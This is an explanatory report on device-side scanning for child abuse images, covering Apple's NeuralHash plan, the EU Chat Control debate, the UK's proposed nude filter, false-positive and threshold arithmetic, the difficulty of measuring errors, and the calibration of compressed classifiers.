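Green Dam was clearly a filter with a second purpose, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a democracy would extend one. Still, some European governments share the worry that filters will be extended. Heise's *Cybersecurity Experts* reported in November 2025 that Italy feared voluntary scanning under a draft EU law might spread to other offences.

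### Lists that nobody may inspect

The public can't check a catalogue of abuse images, because possessing the images is a crime. As safeguards, Apple proposed audits and a rule that each hash had to come from two organisations in different countries. Abelson and colleagues describe an attack that could defeat both.

Suppose someone wants to find every phone that holds a certain protest photo. They take a genuine abuse image and alter it slightly until its perceptual hash equals that of the protest photo. Child-safety organisations examine the altered image, see child abuse and add its hash to their catalogues. Every copy of the protest photo now matches, but an auditor who examines the altered image also sees child abuse. An attacker could similarly corrupt a learned model by planting training images that teach it to react to something unrelated.

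Apple's reviewers would probably have stopped such a case before it led to a police report. But if an account had enough such photos to pass the threshold, strangers at Apple would still have examined them and known whose they were.

### What end-to-end encryption promises

End-to-end encryption is meant to let only the sender and the recipient read a message. A scanner on the phone leaves the encryption intact, but Abelson and colleagues say it makes the encryption "moot" because someone else can still learn what the message contains.

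Scientists have made the same point in open letters about the EU's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics call Chat Control. In September 2025, more than 500 researchers from 34 countries opposed a draft that would have required messaging services to scan for abuse material. They said on-device detection "inherently undermines the protections" of end-to-end encryption, whatever the technique, as quoted in *'Danger to Democracy'*, a page by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* reports that they also warned of a "single point of failure". Every phone would contain a component that processes unencrypted messages, so an attacker who controlled it could bypass the encryption.

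By November 2025, EU governments had dropped compulsory scanning from their draft. Eighteen researchers welcomed this in a second letter, but they also rejected voluntary scanning on devices. According to Heise, they argued that a provider might no longer be able to call its service end-to-end encrypted if it reports scan results to third parties such as the police. Patrick Breyer's *EU ‘Chat Control’ Proposal Still Poses ‘High Risks’* quotes their concern that false accusations would flood investigators and keep them from real cases.

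A third letter had 594 signatures by December 1, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). By then, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports, but the signatories objected to indiscriminate scanning of any private messages. They compared it to a camera in every living room that detects domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. They also warned that companies could pass flagged material to bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, exposing private and possibly legal pictures to more and more people.

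The signatories would still allow the analysis of a person's private messages if a judicial authority had identified that person as a suspect. Bart Preneel, the cryptographer behind the September 2025 letter and co-author of the NeuralHash tests described earlier, told TechRadar that the police should have more power to infiltrate criminal groups where there is real suspicion.

### Whether a private warning is any better

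Abelson and colleagues write that their analysis applies no matter whom the software notifies, even if it only prompts the owner to reconsider.

nadim.computer's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024), written by another opponent of Apple's photo-scanning plan, defends a Google feature that analyses phone calls on the device for signs of fraud and alerts the owner. The author had lobbied against Apple's scan because Apple had built it from the start to report to its own servers and to law enforcement. The author argues that running a model on the phone doesn't imply any such reporting.

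A warning system could still be repurposed, because someone could add a reporting channel later, but it avoids the harms of disclosure. If the phone sends nothing, no stranger examines a mistaken match, and a government can't demand records that nobody collects. Abelson and colleagues themselves mention a local block with a narrow purpose, the software in scanners and copiers that prevents people from copying banknotes.

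### Why Apple dropped its plan

Apple postponed the photo scan in September 2021, about a month after announcing it. Fortune (2021) reported in October that the scan was still on hold amid heavy criticism from security experts. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design and for delaying the launch after outsiders demonstrated attacks on NeuralHash.

In December 2022 Apple abandoned the plan. At the same time it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos.

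Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023. The Heat Initiative, an American campaign group, had asked it to detect and report abuse images in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's privately stored data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He added that searching for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems.

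In 2021 Apple said it would refuse such demands. Its change of mind doesn't prove that governments would have made them, and the company also had its reputation to consider. But it had designed unusually strong protections against misuse and still concluded that the risk was too great.

### Communication Safety

Apple kept the nudity warning for children that it had announced alongside the photo scan. The feature, called Communication Safety, uses a model on the device to recognise nudity and doesn't compare pictures with a catalogue. It can therefore work on new pictures, including one a child has just taken, but it can't distinguish a crime from a harmless nude photo.

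When a child receives a nude picture, the phone blurs it, shows a warning that the child can tap through, and offers ways to get help. If the child tries to send one, the phone shows a similar warning first.

The original plan's only reporting channel was a notice to the parents of children under 13. Abelson and colleagues warned that this notice could out gay or transgender children to their families before the children were ready. They also noted that most threats to children come from people the children know, including relatives, so the adult notified could be the abuser.

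Apple removed the parental notification in November 2021, before releasing the feature. A child can now choose to message a trusted adult, but the phone doesn't do so automatically. The model and the warning stayed much the same, so Apple met this objection by changing only who learned of the result.

The feature originally covered only photos in Apple's Messages app. Apple has since extended it to videos, pictures sent between nearby devices, shared photo albums and live video calls. It is on by default for children under 13. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) reports that Apple is expanding its child safety tools again with iOS 27.

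Apple doesn't learn when the feature detects nudity. This protects the child, but it also means Apple can't count how often the warning is wrong or how often children heed it.

### A compulsory filter in Britain

The British government wants the device to do more than warn. It had been negotiating with Apple and Google since June 8, 2026, but decided that their commitments didn't go far enough, according to the UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). On September 9 it announced that it would prepare a law to make it "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. The filter would have to be on by default and cover the camera and third-party apps. Only an adult who passed an age check could remove the restriction. The government said it would reconsider the need for a law if the companies acted first.

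None of these principles requires the phone to report anyone. But the owner can no longer overrule the classifier, which had limited the harm from its mistakes. A 17-year-old who needed to send a doctor a photo of a rash might be unable to take it, and so might an adult who hadn't passed the age check. Guyomard and colleagues' attacks on SafetyCore also suggest that no classifier can make nude pictures impossible.

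The age check reduces privacy even if the pictures never leave the phone. In their November 2025 letter, the eighteen researchers objected to similar checks in the EU draft. They argued that estimating age requires biometric or behavioural data, and that an identity document reveals far more than a person's age.

A filter that covers every app would also need wide access to the device. Abelson and colleagues warned that a scanner in the operating system could monitor all apps, and that a bug in it could expose everything on the phone. In *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that child safety groups support the law while privacy experts warn about scanning.

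### The reply from child-protection organisations

Child-protection organisations argue that the scientists give too much weight to error. In a reply to an earlier open letter, from 2023, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection acknowledged that no detection system is flawless, but argued that people accept imperfect detection elsewhere as long as safeguards protect the innocent. It added that critics had also predicted widespread false positives from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, but that after years of use "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

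PhotoDNA's record is relevant to Apple's plan, which also involved looking for known images, but less so to models that have the harder task of judging new pictures or conversations. The record also bears only on the argument about mistakes. Companies run PhotoDNA on their own servers, so its record can't settle whether people should accept a scanner on their own phones that reports to someone else, even if it works perfectly.

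The child-protection organisations' stronger reply concerns what would happen without reports. In April 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that finds and catalogues abuse images, issued a joint statement calling for a lasting EU law to secure voluntary detection. The statement warned that less detection and reporting in Europe would harm children, survivors and investigations worldwide.

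A warning works only if the owner wants protection, and someone who collects abuse images will dismiss it. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* made this point about whether Apple's Communication Safety could satisfy the EU proposal, saying that the feature is about keeping children from sending and receiving nudity, whereas the proposal is about catching adults who share abuse material.

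### Who benefits from a warning

| Situation | Private warning | Report to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A child is about to send a nude picture | May stop the child in time | Usually arrives after the picture has gone |
| An adult sends a child a nude picture | Blurs it for the child | May identify the sender |
| An adult stores known abuse images | Has no effect | May start an investigation |
| The classifier misjudges a harmless photo | Costs the owner a tap | May expose the photo to a stranger |

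A warning has a clear advantage when the child takes the picture. The UK government cites an Internet Watch Foundation figure that 91% of online abuse reports in 2024 contained images or videos that children had made themselves, often under pressure. The charity's service for children who want such pictures removed received 394 reports of sexual extortion in 2025, up from 19 in 2022. Extortionists threaten to publish intimate pictures unless the victim obeys, so a warning before the child sends the first picture could prevent the crime. The warning may fail if the child is already too frightened to refuse.

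The warning also appears almost immediately and works offline. No company needs to store flagged pictures or employ people to look at them.

The main drawback is for children who need someone else to act. Recipients can still report a message themselves, and Abelson and colleagues note that encrypted services already use such complaints for moderation. But when an abuser takes the pictures, the warning goes to the abuser, who owns the phone, and the child may never see the pictures to report them.

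## How many innocent people would be flagged

Scientists who oppose scanning predict large numbers of false accusations, but child-protection organisations reply that years of scanning on servers have not produced large numbers of them. Part of the disagreement comes from error rates that look alike but have different denominators, such as the number of images scanned, images flagged or accounts monitored.

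### From an error rate to precision

Bayes' rule shows how precision depends on the base rate. If p is the base rate, t the share of true cases that the classifier detects and f its false positive rate, then

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The numerator is the share of all images that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. If a service carries one billion images a day, one in a million is illegal, and the classifier detects 90% of those, it finds 900 of the 1,000 illegal images each day. Since almost all images are harmless, the number of false flags per day is close to one billion times f.

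| False positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| One in 100,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| One in a million | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| One in 100 million | 900 | about 10 | 99% |

In the top row, the classifier labels 99.9% of images correctly, but only about 1 flag in 1,100 is right.

These quantities are realistic. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* cites WhatsApp's estimate that its users shared 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. For the base rate, the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) reports that Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million. The true share must be somewhat higher because no scan finds everything.

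LinkedIn's figures show how a scanner can have a very low false positive rate but poor precision. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)797* (2023), LinkedIn scanned 8 million images and videos from the EU in the second half of 2021. Its reviewers examined 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed 31. If the scanner flagged all 75, it wrongly flagged about 1 item in 180,000, yet 59% of its flags were wrong.

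The same scanner can also be far more precise on one service than on another. In 2024 LinkedIn found one illegal image among about 24 million items. A scanner with a false positive rate of one in a million would raise about 24 false flags there for each correct one. If illegal images were as common as Microsoft reported, the same scanner would raise 27 correct flags for every 10 false ones.

### How a match threshold changes the arithmetic

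A false flag on one photo matters less if nobody acts until an account has several. Suppose an account holds N photos, and each has the same chance q of a false match, whatever happens to the others. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly j false matches:

P(j) = C(N, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(N − j),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j photos from N. When N is large and q is tiny, the Poisson formula gives almost the same answer and is easier to calculate:

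P(j) ≈ e^(−λ) · λ^j / j!, with λ = N·q.

Here λ is the expected number of false matches in the library, and e is about 2.718. The chance that an innocent account reaches a match threshold of k is the sum of P(j) for every j from k upwards.

At an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of false matches (λ) is 0.1 for a library of 100,000 photos and 1 for a library of a million. The table shows where the chance of wrongly flagging an account with each library falls below Apple's target of one in a trillion.

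| Photos | Match threshold | Chance of a wrongly flagged account |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 18 in a trillion |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.2 in a trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 4.5 in a trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.3 in a trillion |

So 8 matches are enough for the smaller library and 15 for the larger one. Apple's threshold of 30 leaves a wide margin. It would meet the target for a library of nearly 5.8 million photos, or for a million photos with an error rate almost six times as high as Apple assumed. At the rate Apple measured, 3 in 100 million, a library of a million photos would need a threshold of only 6. Apple didn't publish the library size it assumed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the margin was for big libraries and how much for unexpected errors. Open Privacy suggested a different motive, that Apple wanted to catch only prolific offenders.

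Even a low threshold greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If a billion innocent accounts held 10,000 photos each, again with one error per million photos, about 10 million accounts would have at least one false match, about 50,000 would have two or more, and about 165 would have three or more. On average, fewer than one would have four. The "two hits" rule in drafts of EU law would therefore protect most innocent people from chance errors, but still flag tens of thousands.

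### Per image, per account, per year

Apple promised a chance below one in a trillion "for any given account" in its security review, but less than one in a trillion "per year" in a public question-and-answer document, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote. The two targets are equivalent only if the account's risk doesn't build up over time.

The risk of a false alarm builds up if people keep adding photos and old matches continue to count. With a threshold of 8, an account with 100,000 photos has about a 1 in 4 trillion chance of a false alarm. If it grows to a million photos, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, an increase of more than 40 million times for a tenfold larger library. A designer who promises a limit on the yearly risk has to choose the threshold for the largest library an owner will ever have, as Apple tried to do.

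The expected number of wrongly flagged accounts is the chance of wrongly flagging each account multiplied by the number of accounts. For a billion accounts, that number would be 0.001 if the chance were one in a trillion, and 1,000 if it were one in a million.

### When one error brings others

The binomial formula assumes that false matches are independent, but near-duplicate photos violate this assumption. People often take several shots of the same scene, and if the program falsely matches one to a catalogued image, it may falsely match the rest.

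In the worst case, a library of 100,000 photos consists of 10,000 bursts of 10, and all the photos in a burst match or none do. One burst that matches by mistake is enough to pass a threshold of 8, which happens in about 1% of such libraries. Passing a threshold of 30 takes three such bursts, which has a chance of about 1 in 6 million, still far above one in a trillion. The photos in a real burst would not always match or fail to match together, because NeuralHash often gives different hashes to nearly identical pictures. A designer can also remove near-duplicates before counting matches.

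Errors may also concentrate on certain people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared the 96 bits NeuralHash outputs for different kinds of photos. For pictures without people, the bits behaved almost like independent coin tosses. For faces, 30 of the bits were strongly biased towards 0 or 1, and about 14% of all pairs of bits were noticeably related, compared with 0.2% for the other pictures. A well-distributed 96-bit hash should produce its first accidental collision after roughly 280 trillion photos, but NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000 photos of faces. They estimate that it distinguishes faces only as well as an ideal hash of about 31 bits.

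An average error rate can hide this kind of concentration. Suppose 1% of accounts, perhaps those full of portraits, have 100 false matches per million photos and the rest have practically none. The average is still one in a million, but an owner in that 1% with 100,000 photos can expect 10 false matches. A threshold of 8 would flag 78% of these owners, while a threshold of 30 would flag about 1 in 4 million. A high threshold therefore protects against unmeasured differences between accounts as well as against chance.

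Apple's planned second hash on the server raises the same issue. If it confirmed only one in a thousand of NeuralHash's false matches, it would reduce an error rate of one in a million to one in a billion, but if it confirmed half of them, it would only halve the rate.

### What people have measured

Published error rates differ by a factor of more than a million, largely because they describe different things.

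| Program or provider | Errors | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, tested by Apple | 3 | 100 million harmless photos, compared with a catalogue |
| NeuralHash, tested by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | 24 | 202,599 photos of faces, compared with one another |
| PhotoDNA, tested by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | 2 or 64 | The same photos, with a strict or a looser cutoff |
| Google, 2024 | 10 | 1,834 items that software had flagged |
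| Meta, 2024 | about 1,800 | 1.5 million items on which Meta had acted |
| Yubo, a social app, 2024 | 13% | Cases that software had flagged |

Apple's test comes closest to measuring a false positive rate per photo. Its 3 errors in 100 million photos are consistent with a true rate between about 0.6 and 9 in 100 million, well below the one in a million that Apple assumed. Open Privacy objected that this is a small sample compared with what a popular service handles and, more seriously, that Apple didn't describe the photos or give the size of the catalogue. Each entry is another chance for a false match, so doubling the catalogue roughly doubles the rate.

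Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted photos that shared a hash with at least one different photo in the same set. They estimate that the share of such photos would rise from about 0.06% in a set of a million faces to 5.5% in a set of 100 million. A scanner compares innocent photos only with a catalogue, not with each other, so it would not flag 5.5% of them.

A rate per comparison is easier to apply to other image collections. Their set contains about 20 billion pairs, and 12 of them collided, or 1 in 1.7 billion. If catalogued images resembled these portraits as closely as the portraits resembled one another, a catalogue of 200,000 would falsely match about 1 face photo in 8,500. Apple measured a rate of about 1 photo in 33 million. Celebrity portraits are mostly frontal and unusually alike, and Apple's test photos may have contained few faces, but nobody outside Apple can tell how much each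 factor contributed to the difference. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to abuse images to help test the hashes on them, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper.

PhotoDNA counts two pictures as a match if the distance between their hashes is below a cutoff. Earlier researchers recommended a cutoff between 150 and 175 as free of false positives. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match between faces at 150 and 32 at 175. PhotoDNA also missed 24% of the near-identical pairs at 150 and 18% at 175. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the cutoff it uses.

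The European Commission had earlier put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this number to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's developers, which gave no method. Farid, Microsoft and the American clearing house NCMEC had included the same number in a 2008 list of requirements for such software, so it may have been a design goal before anyone quoted it as a result.

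#### Figures from companies

Google's 0.54% is the share of flagged items that reviewers rejected, which means a precision of 99.46%. It covers only hash matching. Calculating a false positive rate would require the number of items scanned, which Google didn't report. If illegal material had been as common in Google's scans as in Microsoft's, Google would have scanned about 680 million items, and its 10 errors would be 1 in 68 million.

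Yubo's 13%, down from 20% in 2023, is also a share of flags, but Yubo's software looks for new images and for adults who approach children sexually. The difference between Yubo's figure and Google's suggests that these tasks are much harder than matching known images, though the comparison is rough because the companies' users and methods also differ.

Meta's 0.12% counts only decisions that it reversed after an appeal. People appealed about 76,900 items in 2024 and won about 1,800 times, or 2.3%. If Meta had been wrong equally often about items that nobody appealed, it would have made about 35,000 errors. That is probably too high, because wrongly accused people have more reason to appeal, but 1,800 is probably too low. The European Commission warned that reversal rates aren't necessarily false positive rates in the statistical sense. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel nevertheless treat Meta's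 figure as support for their own estimates, although the two have different denominators.

#### Classifiers for seized evidence

Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports the highest false positive rates, 5% to 7%. They come from research classifiers at ZAC NRW, the prosecutors' central cybercrime unit in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The classifiers flagged babies in nappies and even flowers. The unit tested them on material police had seized from suspects, and tuned them to miss as little as possible. It doesn't use them in operations.

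Such a rate can be tolerable for seized evidence. If 1,000 of 10,000 seized files are illegal, a classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 900 correct flags and 450 false ones. On the service with a billion images a day, the same classifier would produce 50 million false flags alongside 900 correct ones. Nobody proposes to run it that way, and a stricter score threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more illegal images. Still, we can't infer how precise a classifier would be on everyone's files from a test on suspects' files.

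### The half that German police call irrelevant

Critics of scanning often cite German figures showing that about half of reports are not criminally relevant. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The BKA classed 106,353 of them, or 52%, as criminally relevant under German law. For 2023, a Bundestag paper (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports, just under half of the 180,287 that the BKA shows for that year. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found about the same split in June 2026 and described the irrelevant half as false reports.

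This half is a share of the reports, not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless images that get flagged. If companies had scanned 100 billion German images in 2024, and each of the 99,375 irrelevant reports came from one mistaken flag, the false positive rate would be only about one in a million.

The German figure can also include images that a scanner recognised correctly but that aren't criminal in Germany. This is because American companies report to an American organisation, and the BKA then applies German law. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) explains why other EU countries open fewer investigations than the number of reports they receive: some reports contain too little information, several may concern one suspect, and some show exploitation that national law doesn't treat as criminal. Germany supplied no statistics for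 the Commission's report, and the published German totals aren't broken down by reason.

NCMEC labelled 51% of its reports "informational" in 2022, meaning that they lacked information or showed a viral image that many people had already reported. That share is close to the German one but measures something else.

An image can also be illegal while its apparent sender is innocent. Wilde reports that prosecutors at ZAC NRW declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because someone had hijacked social media accounts to post abuse material. The software had recognised the images correctly, so a test of the classifier would count these cases as successes even though each report pointed to the wrong person.

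Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, objected that the irrelevant reports intrude on intimate privacy, particularly that of minors. Strangers may have looked at a private picture that broke no German law, even when the scanner made no mistake.

### Can anyone measure errors on new material?

Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues that the EU's proposed law treats two problems as one. The first is the false alarms that result from the base rate, which depends on who is searched. Better models or higher thresholds can reduce these. The second is that the scanner's error rate may be impossible to establish, depending on what it searches for.

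Testers can use a catalogue of known material to check whether a program finds the listed images and ignores others. No such catalogue exists for new material. The European Commission's proposal would test detection software on representative samples, but Wilde replies that nobody can assemble a representative sample of unidentified images.

She draws on work that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, after working with Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 5 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to an unseen species is about 5%. The naturalist still can't tell from the catch what that species looks like. The estimate also assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection.

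Her argument is strong for misses but too broad for false alarms. A company can have reviewers examine a random sample of flagged images, whether or not the images are in a catalogue. If the reviewers reject 130 of 1,000, about 13% of all flags are wrong, give or take 2 percentage points. The company also knows how many images it scanned, so it can calculate the false positive rate. LinkedIn's reviewers effectively did this in 2021, when 25 of the 31 images they confirmed were new. The method assumes reviewers judge correctly, which is harder when an image shows a teenager of uncertain age.

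Finding the misses would take far more work. In the earlier example, the classifier misses 100 illegal images a day among almost a billion it clears, or about 1 in 10 million. To find 100 by random sampling, reviewers would have to look at about a billion private images. They could focus on images that scored just below the threshold, but a classifier may give very low scores to the unfamiliar material that is most important to test.

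Testers could also freeze a model, wait for police and hotlines to discover new images, and then run the frozen model on them. This would measure how well the model detects unfamiliar material, but only material that investigators eventually found. Wilde is right that nobody could say how well the model detects the rest.

Hash matching also has this difficulty to some extent. Testers can crop or recompress known images and count how many the program still recognises, but they don't know every way offenders alter pictures. The catalogue may also list a harmless picture by mistake, and a test against the catalogue would count every match with that picture as correct.

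The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, made a related error when it asked the hosting company Flokinet to remove two supposed child abuse videos. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer at work, and the other was a song by an opera singer. Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the BKA had automatically collected links from criminal platforms without checking each one. It withdrew the request four days later.

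Wilde would let companies continue to match known material if they measured errors on unfiltered traffic and published the results. For new material, she wants authorities to require a plan before companies start using a scanner. The plan would state who will establish the right answers, how, when and against what baseline. It could use sampled flags and later discoveries. But on encrypted services, checking even a sample of flags would require phones to send private pictures to reviewers, so measuring the error would itself reduce privacy.

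### The false accusations that did not come

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* cites PhotoDNA's record and questions the basis for the scientists' estimate that scanning a single messaging app in the EU would cause "millions of errors every day".

The number of innocent people flagged depends on the technology. If a program scanned the 4.5 billion photos that WhatsApp carried each day in 2017, it would wrongly flag 4.5 million photos a day worldwide at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 4,500 at a rate of one in a million, and 135 at the rate Apple measured. So the scientists' estimate is plausible for a classifier that judges new pictures or conversations, but far too high for good hash matching.

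The record supports the Centre on known images. Google had only 10 rejected matches in the EU in 2024, and that figure counts errors before reviewers corrected them. But the record consists mainly of mistakes that reviewers noticed or users successfully appealed, and even a small share of errors can affect many people on a large service. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite documented cases in which a false flag had severe consequences for the person involved.

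If a company moved from matching known images to classifying new ones, its false flags could rise from one in millions of images to one in thousands. Past success with PhotoDNA, which matches known images, would not lower that rate.

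## Whether a small model's score can set the escalation threshold

Many designs use a classifier's score as a probability. If a payment scores 0.03 for fraud, they use a 3% chance of fraud to calculate whether a second look is worth the cost. This works only if about 3% of payments with that score are fraudulent.

A model can rank cases well without meeting this condition. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.1 into 0.01 without changing the order of the cases or the AUC, which depends only on that order. But a threshold of 0.85 would catch the case that scored 0.9 before the change and miss it afterwards. The order is enough to send reviewers the 1,000 most suspicious payments of the day, but deciding whether the thousandth is worth reviewing requires a probability.

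Each phone also has to apply the threshold without access to other phones' scores. Suppose the same photo scores 0.9 on a new phone and 0.6 on an old one, because the old phone runs a more heavily compressed model. With a common threshold of 0.8, reviewers would see the photo only if it came from the new phone.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer. To test this, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

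ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − confidence|.

For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.07, or 7%.

This average can be misleading when true cases are rare. Suppose a classifier correctly clears 999,000 photos with almost complete confidence and flags another 1,000 with a confidence of 0.95, but only half of those flags are right. The ECE is only 0.001 × 0.45, or 0.045%, even though confidence is 45 percentage points too high on the flagged photos, the only ones that lead to any action. Designers of an escalation system therefore need to check calibration separately among flagged cases and those near the threshold.

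### Correcting the scores

A neural network first computes a raw number z for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant T before the conversion:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

If the logits are 3 for "fraud" and 0 for "legitimate", the probability of fraud is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. Changing T never changes the most likely answer, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and the ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

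Developers choose T using labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no mistakes on those examples, the best-fitting T makes it completely certain of every prediction. They suggest never letting T raise the model's confidence. This problem is a real risk with rare material. If one photo in a million is illegal, a random set of 10,000 photos will almost certainly contain none, and a classifier that clears every photo will make no mistakes.

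With two categories, temperature scaling also leaves the inputs ranked in the same order, so it can bring the scores closer to actual fraud rates without making the model any better at distinguishing fraud from ordinary payments.

### What compression does to scores

Developers have three main ways to shrink a model to fit on a device. Quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Pruning removes weights or whole layers that contribute little. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities of a large "teacher". Any of these can change what a score means, so a correction fitted to the original model may not work for the compressed one.

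#### Quantization

Rounding the weights shifts the logits slightly. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the model's answer stays the same if no logit moves by more than half the gap between the top two. Answers with a small gap are therefore the most likely to change, and these are the cases that an escalation threshold has to sort. In one test in *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a 4-bit model gave a different answer from the original on about 17% of new inputs, with the changes concentrated near the boundary between categories.

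Quantization sometimes improves calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested 16 quantization methods on 10 models that match pictures with text. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 evaluations with 8-bit models. But among models trained on noisy web data, the ECE rose by an average of 49%. Retuning a single scaling constant, a form of temperature scaling, brought the average ECE of fully quantized models down to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the uncompressed originals. So developers can repair much of the damage by recalibrating after compression, although the result in these tests depended heavily on the quality of the tuning data.

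Overall accuracy can hide a more important loss. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, converted four breast-cancer classifiers to 8 bits and tested them on a few hundred mammograms. The accuracy of one, Wide ResNet-50, fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%, but its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, fell from 65.1% to 51.5%.

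Kotla and Gomez also compared the original and compressed versions of each model image by image. For another model, ResNet-50, the 8-bit version was right on only 30% of the images where the two versions' outputs clearly differed, compared with 71% of the other images. Some of this gap is expected, because there were only two possible answers and one version must be wrong whenever they disagree. Still, for all four models, disagreement identified errors better than the compressed model's own confidence did. Checking for disagreement needs no labelled data, but it requires the original model, so it is more useful for testing before release than for deciding cases on a phone.

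#### Pruning

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from a speech recognizer and tested it on 26,417 recordings from speakers of different backgrounds. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words.

| Layers removed, out of 32 | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
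| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% |

A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that removing two layers had improved the model, although it had become worse for the group it already served worst. In two smaller models, the average also got worse immediately, so the damage was easier to notice. In another collection of recordings, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen. The study measured transcription errors rather than calibration, but a classifier that looks for threats in transcripts would receive less accurate text from Black speakers, however well calibrated its scores were.

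The evidence on how pruning affects confidence is mixed. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, found that training a network with many of its connections missing made overconfidence worse. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) reports that its best pruned models were underconfident where the full models were overconfident. Developers can correct either tendency with temperature scaling, but *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) points out that a single temperature can't restore a pruned model's lost distinctions between categories.

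#### Distillation

Standard distillation transfers a teacher model's accuracy to its student but not necessarily its calibration, according to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026). In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), neural-network students were overconfident on the larger sets of patients. Temperature scaling shifted all their scores together but didn't correct the ranges that were most wrong. On some datasets, the neural-network students also had wider gaps in error rates between groups of patients than their teachers did, while students built from decision trees usually narrowed these gaps.

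Distillation can still produce the best model that fits on a device. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained detectors on 70,000 driving images and converted them to 8 bits. The large teacher lost 23% of its detection accuracy in the conversion, while a distilled student a quarter of its size lost 5.6%. The student's precision was 0.748, compared with 0.653 for an identical model trained without a teacher, and both found about 42% of the objects. Karjol and Hanna call this better calibration, but they didn't measure whether scores matched outcomes. Distillation didn't help with the rarer road users. Before conversion, the student scored 0.450 for cyclists, about the same as the model without a teacher, while the teacher scored 0.522.

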